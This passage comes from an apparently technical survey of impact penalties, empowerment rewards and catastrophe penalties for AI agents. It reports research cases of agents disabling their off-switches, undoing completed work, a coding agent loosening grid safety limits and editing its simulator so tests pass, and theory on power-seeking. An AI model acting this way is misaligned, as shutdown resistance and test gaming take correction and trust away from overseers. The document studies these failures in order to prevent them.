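| Divided by SCALE (2.40) | 0 | 0.625 | 0.042 |

Backing up lowers the task reward by only 0.05 on average, so it scores higher than immediate deletion when λ exceeds about 0.086 and higher than doing nothing until λ reaches 21.6. The designer therefore has a wide range of workable weights.

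Unlike a catastrophe term, AUP penalises deletions even when nobody turns out to need the files, because each deletion makes the old analysis impossible. Its drawback is that it also penalises deleting worthless files if an auxiliary goal happens to use them.

The auxiliary goals don't have to be sensible. Turner and colleagues generated each goal by assigning every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and found that five such goals were enough to prevent side effects in a small test world. This suggests that different goals have much in common, since otherwise a designer would need an enormous number of random goals to find one that protected the right thing.

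### Penalising every change or only losses

Relative reachability penalises only losses, while AUP also penalises gains. This seems perverse, since people don't usually object when an agent makes more things possible. Suppose a fourth auxiliary goal is to install a large program, with an attainable value of 0.2 on the full disk and 0.9 once there is room. The agent's task is to free that space, but doing so now adds 0.7 to the change that AUP penalises. The scaled penalty for backing up and deleting rises from 0.042 to 0.31, and doing nothing becomes the better choice at λ = 2.9. If only losses counted, that would not happen until λ = 23.4.

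Turner and colleagues accept this drawback because penalising every change discourages an agent from resisting shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch off a misbehaving agent. Its attainable values fall to zero if it does nothing, but stay high if it hides or disables the switch. A penalty on losses alone would not deter this escape, whereas a penalty on every change treats it as a large impact. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured impact by comparison with an agent that had done nothing from the start. Their agent disabled the off-switch when only losses were penalised, but left it alone when all changes were.

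### The choice of baseline

An impact penalty also needs a baseline for comparison, and each of the three usual baselines can cause a different kind of bad behaviour.

The starting state is the most obvious baseline, but it can give the agent a reason to resist other people's changes, as Amodei and colleagues warned. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt. On a shared disk, an agent with this baseline might stop a colleague from deleting their own old files.

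A designer can instead compare the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer then eats in both cases, so the agent has no reason to interfere. However, the agent may undo its own work. In another test world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A disk-space agent could similarly free the space, collect the reward and then fill the disk with junk.

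The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The penalty for rescuing the vase then applies only at the moment of the rescue, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue later. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent schedules a file deletion for midnight, no file is missing when its action is compared with doing nothing. By midnight, the baseline includes the deletion, because the scheduled job will run even if the agent does nothing at that step.

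The usual fix is to simulate several steps of inaction after the action and compare them with several steps of inaction without it. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, with staying on as the only auxiliary goal. At γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. In the simple comparison, disabling the switch immediately has a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waits one step could still disable it on the next. When the simulation continues the inaction, the agent that waited is shut down, so the penalty for disabling the switch becomes large.

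Inaction can be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. An agent compared with that crash would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The stepwise baseline also gives the agent no reward for tidying up after itself. If every change counts, the agent incurs one penalty for moving a file and another for putting it back.

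*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) replaces the penalty with an extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks. The paper reports that this reward gives the agent no incentive to interfere with changes it did not cause, but it leaves worlds with chance events to future work.

### Results in gridworlds

*Conservative Agency* compared seven methods in five small worlds. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner (Options), bump into a pacing person (Damage), disable its off-switch (Correction), rescue a vase and then put it back (Offset), or stop a pallet on its way to someone (Interference).

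| Method | Worlds failed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Correction, Offset |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Offset |
| AUP, losses only | Correction |
| AUP without a model of the world | Correction |
| Full AUP | None |

The version of AUP that passed every test planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. Few agents on real computers will have such a model, and without it AUP failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised every change, so the results are stronger evidence for those two choices than for counting goals instead of states.

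A penalty with a bad baseline can be worse than no penalty. On Krakovna and colleagues' scale, where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi world with the starting-state baseline. Its discounted version scored 0 in the vase world with the baseline of inaction from the start. With the stepwise baseline, it did well in both. The researchers chose the best of eight penalty weights for each method using a performance score that the agent never saw. A designer who had such a score for real work could probably use it as the reward.

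### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells live, die and spread across a grid. Agents receive separate grades for reward and side effects. The benchmark's first agents performed their tasks well but caused large side effects.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife. SafeLife has billions of states, while the earlier gridworlds had dozens, so the researchers could not calculate values for many random goals. They used one auxiliary goal instead. A program learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent its first 1.1 million steps building up the auxiliary goal and learning how much of its reward was attainable, then trained on the full AUP reward.

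The side-effect measure compared where the green cells ended up with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. The task reward did not depend on green cells. The table compares AUP with ordinary PPO training, which used only the task reward.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
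| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO |

For comparison, the researchers penalised every cell that differed from its starting value. With this simpler penalty, the agent caused fewer side effects in two of the static worlds than it did with AUP, but it earned less reward. In the world with randomly appearing cells, it usually earned nothing, as one would expect with a starting-state baseline in a world that changes by itself.

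AUP's success with a single meaningless goal is impressive but limited. The researchers tested agents in the same worlds where they had trained them, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more worlds. Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher weights made it stop moving. AUP also doesn't prevent damage during training, because the agent is still learning what to avoid.

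### A related penalty with language-model agents

AUP is hard to apply to a language-model agent, because someone would have to estimate the best it could do on each auxiliary goal after every possible command. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but replace the attainable values with scores from other models, which they call overseers:

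penalty(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

Here qᵢ is an overseer's score, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The penalty was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for ethical violations such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each available action for usefulness, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations. A controller adjusted the penalty's weight during play to meet a target violation rate. The results below are averages over ten runs of one game.

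| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about the same reward. This shows that weaker models can restrain a stronger one through an AUP-style sum, but it is little evidence about preserving options. The overseers judged how an action looked on their chosen dimension, and nobody measured what the player could still do afterwards. Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it also penalizes actions that an overseer considers kinder than the baseline. The penalty only guided choices during play, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from training on such a reward.

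### Whose options the agent preserves

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent itself can still do. Suppose the disk-space agent copies the only dataset to storage the owner can't open, then deletes the original. The agent could still rerun the analysis, so its penalty would be close to zero even though the owner has lost the data.

Paying an agent to keep its own options open also gives it a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) makes a broader claim, that this incentive arises under most rewards even if nobody adds an option term. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the paper's definition of the power an agent has in state s:

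Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best return the agent could get from s onwards, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, and the fraction at the front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

The main theorem of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* is that if the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, the first state gives at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" here means most of the ways to assign the same rewards to different states. For example, suppose an agent will end up in one of ten final states, one of which is "switched off". In only a tenth of the ways to assign ten different rewards to those states does "switched off" get the highest reward. In the rest, the agent does better by staying on. The tendency to seek power isn't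 universal, and the paper includes a small world where the move that gives more power is less likely to be the best one.

Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish that AI agents will try to disempower humanity. An agent can want to keep its options open and also want many other things, just as a person can find money useful without being willing to rob a bank. The counting is also easy to manipulate. A designer could replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent only counts sheep. By the same count, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland and staying there. If that seems absurd because all the sheep-counting states are equally dull, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the reward it has, so what it would do under a shuffled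 version reveals little about its behaviour.

These are good objections to a prediction about agents in general, but they are less reassuring when a designer adds an option term. The term directly rewards the agent for staying able to act, so the designer has reason to worry even without a theorem about most rewards. In the gridworlds, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off-switches. Thorstad's point about degree still applies, since an agent with a small option weight and a large penalty for disobedience may accept shutdown.

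### Human empowerment as a reward

The alternative is to reward the agent for keeping people's options open, which requires a measure of how much people can do. A common one is empowerment, which doesn't require the agent to know what the person wants. Empowerment is the amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions carry about what happens next. It is 2 bits for someone who can reliably choose among four outcomes, and zero if every action leads to the same outcome.

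Krakovna and colleagues explain how empowerment differs from their own measure, relative reachability. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes a person can bring about, but not on which ones. If an agent destroyed a vase and replaced it with another object, empowerment might not change, while relative reachability would record the loss of every state with the vase.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They reasoned that a programmer typing predictable text has little influence over the result, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a real choice begins. Their method uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is in programs written by people, then trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If each token had a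 probability of 0.9 and the threshold were 0.5, the assistant would learn to write six tokens and stop, because seven would have a total probability of 0.48. It would also learn to stop before any token with a probability of 0.3.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over a conventionally fine-tuned assistant.

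These results are useful for a writing aid, but predictability is a dangerous substitute for empowerment in an agent that takes actions. The command that wipes the directory may be the most predictable line in a clean-up script, and the method never checks what the text will do when it runs. User preference is also weak evidence of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that training for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines people's power in the long run.

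Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define power by the goals a person can attain. For each possible goal, C is the chance that the person will attain it, discounted for delay and allowing for human mistakes. The person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The recommended setting, ζ = 2, favours reliable options. Two goals that the person can attain with certainty give 1 bit, while four goals that each have a 50% chance of being attained give 0 bits, the same as one certain goal.

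Suppose the three goals in the AUP table belong to the disk's owner, who has already achieved a fourth. The owner has 1.56 bits of power if the agent does nothing, 1.48 if it backs up and deletes, and 0.72 if it deletes immediately. This measure ranks the three options in the same order as AUP, but unlike AUP, it would count the owner's loss even if the agent kept a copy that only the agent could read.

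The full objective also combines power across people and over time, and a parameter ξ sets how much extra protection it gives those with the least power. At ξ = 2, no gain for three people who have 1 bit of power each can justify taking another person's last bit.

Heitzig and Potham derive several behaviours from this objective. The agent would sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible act, because the order might be a mistake and because obeying ends the person's chance to reconsider. In their example, the person makes a mistake 10% of the time. One confirmation raises the discounted chance of getting the intended result from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly, so the agent asks once and then obeys.

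Some other behaviours are less welcome. The agent would usually let people pause it, but in most cases it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then lose its help permanently. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them cooperate. Rewarding human power therefore doesn't remove the shutdown problem, since an agent that is useful to people can count its own survival as one of their options. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume a small chance that it will malfunction, so that it avoids making people dependent on it. Their analysis is theoretical, although an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), included a learning experiment in a gridworld and listed many of the same unwanted incentives.

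### Helping one person at another's expense

A reward based only on the user's power doesn't protect anyone else. On a shared server, an agent could free up space for its user by deleting a colleague's files. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

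| What the assistant could do | Maximising user empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stopped on the bystander's goal. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. In the last condition, the goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when they moved near the user. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do so, according to Yang and colleagues, because its empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Empowerment was the safer of the two objectives here, especially for the most capable assistant, but it still harmed the bystander in more than a quarter of the grids.

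Adding the bystander's empowerment to the reward increased that empowerment in 52% of 106 grids in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The combined reward gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues found no objective basis for choosing any particular weights. The combined reward also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which would be difficult on a server with hundreds of users.

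## Defining and penalising catastrophic actions

Some losses are too serious for a designer to want to weigh them against anyone's options. If a hospital's disk holds the only copy of its patient records, no amount of freed space makes up for deleting them. The catastrophe term covers losses like this, which the designer names in advance. It requires a definition that a program can apply to every attempt, and a rule for how the reward changes when an attempt meets it.

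### Four ways to define the class

The simplest definition is a list of forbidden commands. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives four examples of dangerous commands. One deletes a folder, two discard work that version control hasn't saved, and one overwrites a shared code history. A program can check a command against a list before running it, so a list can be used to block harmful actions as well as penalise them. But deleting a whole folder is also the normal way to remove temporary files, and a short script can delete the same folder without using a listed command. A command's wording may also give little indication of its effect. In the July 2026 deletions that The Decoder reported, the same command would have been harmless if the HOME variable had pointed to a temporary directory.

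The designer can avoid this problem by testing the resulting state, for example by requiring that at least one readable copy of every protected file remains, however the agent went about its work. Like other final-state checks, this test still misses leaked secrets and files that nobody thought to protect. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) cites a definition by Moldovan and Abbeel that needs no list, under which a state is fatal if the agent can't return from it to its starting state. That definition also treats permanently deleting worthless files as fatal.

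A damage threshold covers unforeseen kinds of harm if the designer can measure them in a common unit, such as hours of lost work. But with a limit of ten hours, an agent could destroy nine hours of work on each of fifty occasions without any of these losses counting as a catastrophe. Hans and colleagues (2008) set the threshold on the agent's return, which works only if the reward reflects the damage.

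A judge model can read the whole attempt and consider context, such as whether the owner approved the deletion. Its weakness is false alarms. Suppose 1 attempt in 10,000 is catastrophic, and the judge catches every catastrophe but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless attempts. It will then flag about 100 harmless attempts for each real catastrophe, so about 99% of the penalties will be mistakes. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) used a scoring model to identify bad text. Scores ran from about −7 to 7, and only text below −5 counted as bad. This threshold excluded most text that was merely nonsensical or irrelevant, but it also missed some undesirable text.

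For the disk-space agent, a state test is the best starting point, because a program can reliably check for surviving copies. A judge could then assess disclosure and permission, which the state of the disk doesn't show.

### What happens to the reward

A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount for every catastrophic attempt, so an agent that has already destroyed one protected file loses nothing more by destroying the rest. A penalty scaled to the damage gives the agent a reason to stop: at 2 points per file, destroying one file subtracts 2 points and destroying fifty subtracts 100. Unlike a fixed penalty, however, a scaled penalty requires a measure of damage, and the agent may still destroy a few files if completing the task earns more points than the penalty subtracts.

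A designer can also end the attempt, as SafeAct-Env does after an unapproved irreversible action, so that the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the agent earns 1 point for each step the pole stays upright. Dropping the pole ends the attempt, and the agent needs no separate penalty because it loses the points from the remaining steps.

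The effect reverses when the agent expects to lose points by continuing. If K is the penalty and V is the total reward the agent expects from carrying on, catastrophe is the better choice whenever

−K > V

Suppose the disk-space agent loses 0.01 points per command, to encourage speed, and cannot free the space in its remaining 300 commands. Carrying on would lose it 3 points. If destroying protected data ends the attempt with a penalty of 2 points, the agent scores higher by destroying the data. The designer can prevent this by also deducting the per-command penalty for every unused command when a catastrophe ends the attempt, or by letting the agent stop safely at any time without a penalty.

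Ending the attempt also limits what the agent can learn. If every attempt ends at the moment of deletion, the agent never practises restoring a backup or telling the owner what happened.

### Harm that arrives late

Discounting can make even a huge penalty negligible. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 500 steps after the mistake counts for

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

of its size. A loss of 100 points then subtracts only 0.66 points, which is less than the 1 point the agent gets for freeing the space immediately. The loss would have to exceed 152 points to cancel that reward. With γ = 0.999, the loss of 100 would subtract 61 points, and with γ = 1, it would subtract all 100.

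Setting γ to 1 is therefore the simplest remedy when attempts have a limited length. Otherwise, the designer can apply the penalty when the agent causes the harm rather than when someone notices it. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file at step 10 and a report that needs it fails at step 510, the designer should apply the penalty at step 10.

### Events too rare to learn from

Suppose the agent destroys needed data in 1 attempt out of 10,000. The chance of seeing this at least once in 1,000 attempts is

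1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

If an agent takes a catastrophic action in an average of 1 in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 attempts will contain none more than 90% of the time. When that happens, even a very large penalty has no direct effect on training. A designer would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophic action.

Such low rates are realistic. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), an article by a software practitioner, reports that OpenAI's simulations found destructive behaviour in 0.019% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. At those rates, the chance of seeing at least one example in 1,000 attempts is 17% for Sol and 3% for GPT-5.5.

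Measuring rates this low takes a great deal of data. For harmful text, OpenAI simulated Sol's deployment on real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5, the estimated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer violations. OpenAI also cautions that its automatic grader may be less precise when the behaviour is rare.

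Zhao and colleagues explain that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad outputs and so gets fewer corrections. The remaining risk can still matter, because a failure with a one-in-a-million probability will happen about a thousand times in a billion uses.

### Making dangerous cases common in training

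One remedy is to train the agent in situations where it is likely to go wrong, as OpenAI did with conflicting user edits for GPT-5.3-Codex and the model before it. If such a situation raises the chance of a destructive action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, developers can expect about 100 examples in 1,000 attempts.

The agent may then learn that the world is far more dangerous than it is. In this example, the average penalty per attempt is 1,000 times larger than in ordinary use. A designer can correct for this by dividing each penalty by 1,000. If the original penalty is 100, the agent receives about 100 penalties of 0.1 instead of a roughly one-in-ten chance of a single penalty of 100. The expected total is the same, but the training signal is much steadier.

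A simulator can also penalise the risk of a catastrophe instead of the outcome. With a catastrophe weight of 3 and the 2% risk from the disk-space example, it can subtract 0.06 points from every immediate deletion, where an ordinary penalty would subtract 3 points from one in fifty. Each immediate deletion then receives the same reward whether or not it causes a catastrophe. This works only if the simulator's builders estimated the risk correctly.

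It is hard to tell how much such training contributes in commercial models, because it is combined with other changes. OpenAI also changed the instructions for the command-line version of GPT-5.3-Codex so that the model would resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. GPT-6 Astra took fewer destructive actions than Sol in tests, but OpenAI had made changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning.

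Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, automates the search for dangerous cases by training a second model to produce outputs that score badly but that the main model might plausibly write. The main model then learns to make those outputs less likely while continuing its ordinary training. In a small test, a model completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of offensive words. Ordinary training lowered this probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a much smaller final value, with almost the same average reward.

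The method also gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs in models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, even though the main model received half as many updates. These models wrote at most 100 tokens and took no actions. Zhao and colleagues expect the second model to learn less if the main model rarely misbehaves to begin with, as with an agent that fails once in 10,000 attempts. For an agent with access to files, the second model would be good at destroying them, so the designer would have to keep it from leaking.

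### Learning to fear what comes before a catastrophe

Lipton and colleagues studied agents that learn about a catastrophe and then forget it. They used deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action and learn from a store of recent experience. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe for long enough, examples of it drop out of the store. The network then stops assigning those states a low value, and the agent repeats the mistake. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the examples that include it still drop out of the store.

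One experiment trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on a game in which a player walks left or right on a hill. Higher positions earn more points, but going too far in either direction makes the player fall. The DQN soon learned to avoid the edges, but with further training it settled on always walking uphill, and fell.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts danger. After each catastrophe, the program saves the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It trains the fear network on equal numbers of both, and never throws the dangerous examples away. The target for the agent's value estimate then becomes

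r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ·F(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next state s′, F(s′) is the predicted probability that a catastrophe is near, and λ is the weight on fear. The agent therefore loses reward for approaching the edge, even on occasions when it doesn't fall.

In the hill game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 attempts. Simply replaying catastrophes more often did not improve on the ordinary DQN. On Atari, intrinsic fear raised the reward in both Asteroids and Seaquest. It also reduced lost lives in Asteroids, but the rate of lost lives in Seaquest stayed about the same.

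The warning has to come while the agent can still avoid the catastrophe. In Cart-Pole, a fear network trained on only the last few moves before a fall warned too late for the agent to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues treated the last 20 states before each fall as dangerous.

They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most ε, an accurate fear network lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the reduction is at most 0.005.

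This guarantee is much less useful for an agent that deletes files. Lipton and colleagues assume that good behaviour rarely comes close to catastrophe, noting that a parked car can't be underwater a second later. An agent clearing a disk, however, is always one command away from deleting the wrong folder, so ε could be close to 1. The fear network would have to take the proposed command as input along with the state, and it would need examples of real or simulated data loss.

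The right amount of fear is also hard to choose. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez and Sahin, 2025) presents a later version for terminal states that give the agent no feedback. When Sanchez and Sahin changed the threshold at which fear became active, the agent behaved in a range of ways that they compare to anxiety disorders.

### Training on the worst outcomes

A rare disaster can go unnoticed in an average over many good results. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst fraction α of outcomes, so at α = 0.05 it is the average of the worst 5%.

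The table applies this to the disk-space example, with 1 point for freeing the space and −10 for destroying needed data. Destructive attempts earn −9, assuming they also free the space.

| Course of action | Average | Worst 20% | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.75 | −0.25 | −3.6 |
| Back up first, then delete | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ask the owner | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

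The worst 5% of immediate deletions are the 2% that earn −9 and another 3% that earn 0, so they average −3.6. Value at risk, a related measure, is only the outcome at the boundary of the worst 5%. It is 0 for both immediate deletion and backing up, so it doesn't reflect the loss.

CVaR gives backing up the same score as doing nothing, because backing up fails 10% of the time and so its worst 5% of attempts all earn 0. A designer can avoid this weakness by applying CVaR only to the damage and using the ordinary average for the task.

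Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained language models with an equivalent formula:

CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α)·E[max(η − Z, 0)] }

Here Z is the reward and η is a threshold that the program learns during training. The formula penalises only outcomes below η, and dividing by α makes each penalty larger. For immediate deletion at α = 0.05, the best η is 0, and the formula gives 0 − 20 × 0.02 × 9 = −3.6, as in the table.

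In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, a 70-million-parameter model trained with an earlier CVaR method on the worst 10% of its replies had an average safety score of 8.48 on its worst 20%. Training on the worst 90% instead gave a score of 5.57, and the untrained model scored −2.83. Over the worst 80% of replies, the two trained models were much closer, at 9.14 and 8.74. They also trained a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it should be. That model scored 8.54 on the worst 20%.

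The smallest α used in training, where α is the share of worst attempts being averaged, was 0.1. That is much too large to single out an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If such an event carried a loss of 100, it would change the average of the worst 10% by only about 0.1. Lowering α to 0.0001 would make the average reflect the full loss, but then only about one attempt in 10,000 would contribute to the estimate.

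Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, address the lack of data with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the losses above a threshold and uses it to estimate still larger ones. They tested the method on financial hedging, where moderate losses give some information about severe ones. It would be less useful for an agent handling files if nearly every attempt loses nothing and one in 10,000 loses everything.

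Other work adds tail measures to the methods developers use for language-model agents. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) generalises group-relative training to include an earlier CVaR algorithm as a special case. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, consider several agents working in sequence and define the total loss as the largest loss at any step, so harmless steps can't offset a disastrous one. They divide an overall risk budget among the agents. If the agent that inspects the disk has a 1% chance of exceeding the loss limit and the agent that deletes files has a 4% chance, the chance that either does so is at most 5%. Their experiments used game-like control tasks, with language-model agents only as an illustration.

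### The case that fixed objectives lead to catastrophe

All these remedies assume that the designer can specify what counts as a catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that for a sufficiently capable agent, nobody can specify this fully enough in advance. The argument concerns objectives that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment, and that score outcomes rather than the actions leading to them.

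One definition of catastrophe compares the agent with two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected result when an agent that knows its environment pursues an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. For example, a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

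Performance is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results under the unrelated objective. This definition is much broader than a class of forbidden actions, and wiping one user's folder wouldn't necessarily count as catastrophic.

The main example is a coding agent that manages an energy grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This improves its score but raises the risk of a severe blackout. An incompetent agent could hardly do this, since it would struggle to get any code change accepted.

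The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. It also assumes that the designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable, and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Under these conditions, an objective can keep performance above V† only if it contains at least this much information about the designer's preferences:

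I ≥ (1/p) · KL(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

The KL factor measures how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. For each outcome, a capable agent that tries to attain it has some average chance of success across possible environments. The factor p is the highest of these averages. If p is one in a million, the designer has to identify about a million safe outcomes before one is likely to be possible.

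Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on the numbers. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a small dataset. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total by suggesting that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying a safe outcome can take far less information than describing it completely. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits. Their conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare.

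They also consider an agent that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. If the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, neither p nor the multiplier changes. Real preferences probably generalise between groups too, a case they leave to future work.

Limiting the agent's capability is one way to avoid this problem. Marklund and colleagues prove that even an objective with very little information can produce a better result than V₀ if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. In their model, the agent loses reward for moving away from a harmless starting policy. The proof requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, and it doesn't establish how strong the limit should be. In practice, developers can keep a model close to its pretrained version or stop training early, but both measures also limit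 how useful the agent can become.

### Whether a catastrophe term escapes the result

The theorem still applies if the designer adds a penalty for catastrophic outcomes, because a task score minus a penalty is a single score for outcomes, whatever the penalty's weight. Marklund and colleagues explicitly include rewards that combine tests, human feedback and written principles. The designer could forbid the grid agent from changing the safety limits or the simulator, but the agent might then find another way to reduce the number of recorded outages. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can rule out any failure once someone has identified it, but they object that there are too many possible failures to list.

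The theorem covers only objectives based on outcomes, so a penalty on actions may fall outside it. In the coding example, however, the outcome includes the logs of what the agent did, so a penalty calculated from those logs is based on the outcome. Even a penalty that falls outside the theorem does not guarantee safety, because the agent may achieve the same result with a permitted action.

More importantly, developers usually stop training today's agents early and then freeze the model, so the deployed agent, unlike the theorem's, doesn't explicitly search for the policy with the highest score. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. They suggest updating the objective as the agent works, so that people can correct it before it does serious damage.

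The best defence of the catastrophe term is that it can take information from the environment as well as from the designer. For example, a penalty on any large departure from an inaction baseline depends on the grid as it already exists, whereas the theorem requires the designer to have fully fixed the objective in advance. The penalty also points to a safe option that is always available, since Marklund and colleagues agree that an agent that does nothing leaves the utility with its contemporary value. People's preferences are also related to what is attainable. Engineers built the grid to serve people, so outcomes close to the present one are far better than outcomes chosen at random.

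This reply is a strong answer to the theorem but harder to put into practice. The designer still has to measure departures accurately. A capable agent also has an incentive to look for harmful changes that the measure does not detect, such as damage that appears only after the comparison with inaction has ended.

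## Setting the weights between the terms

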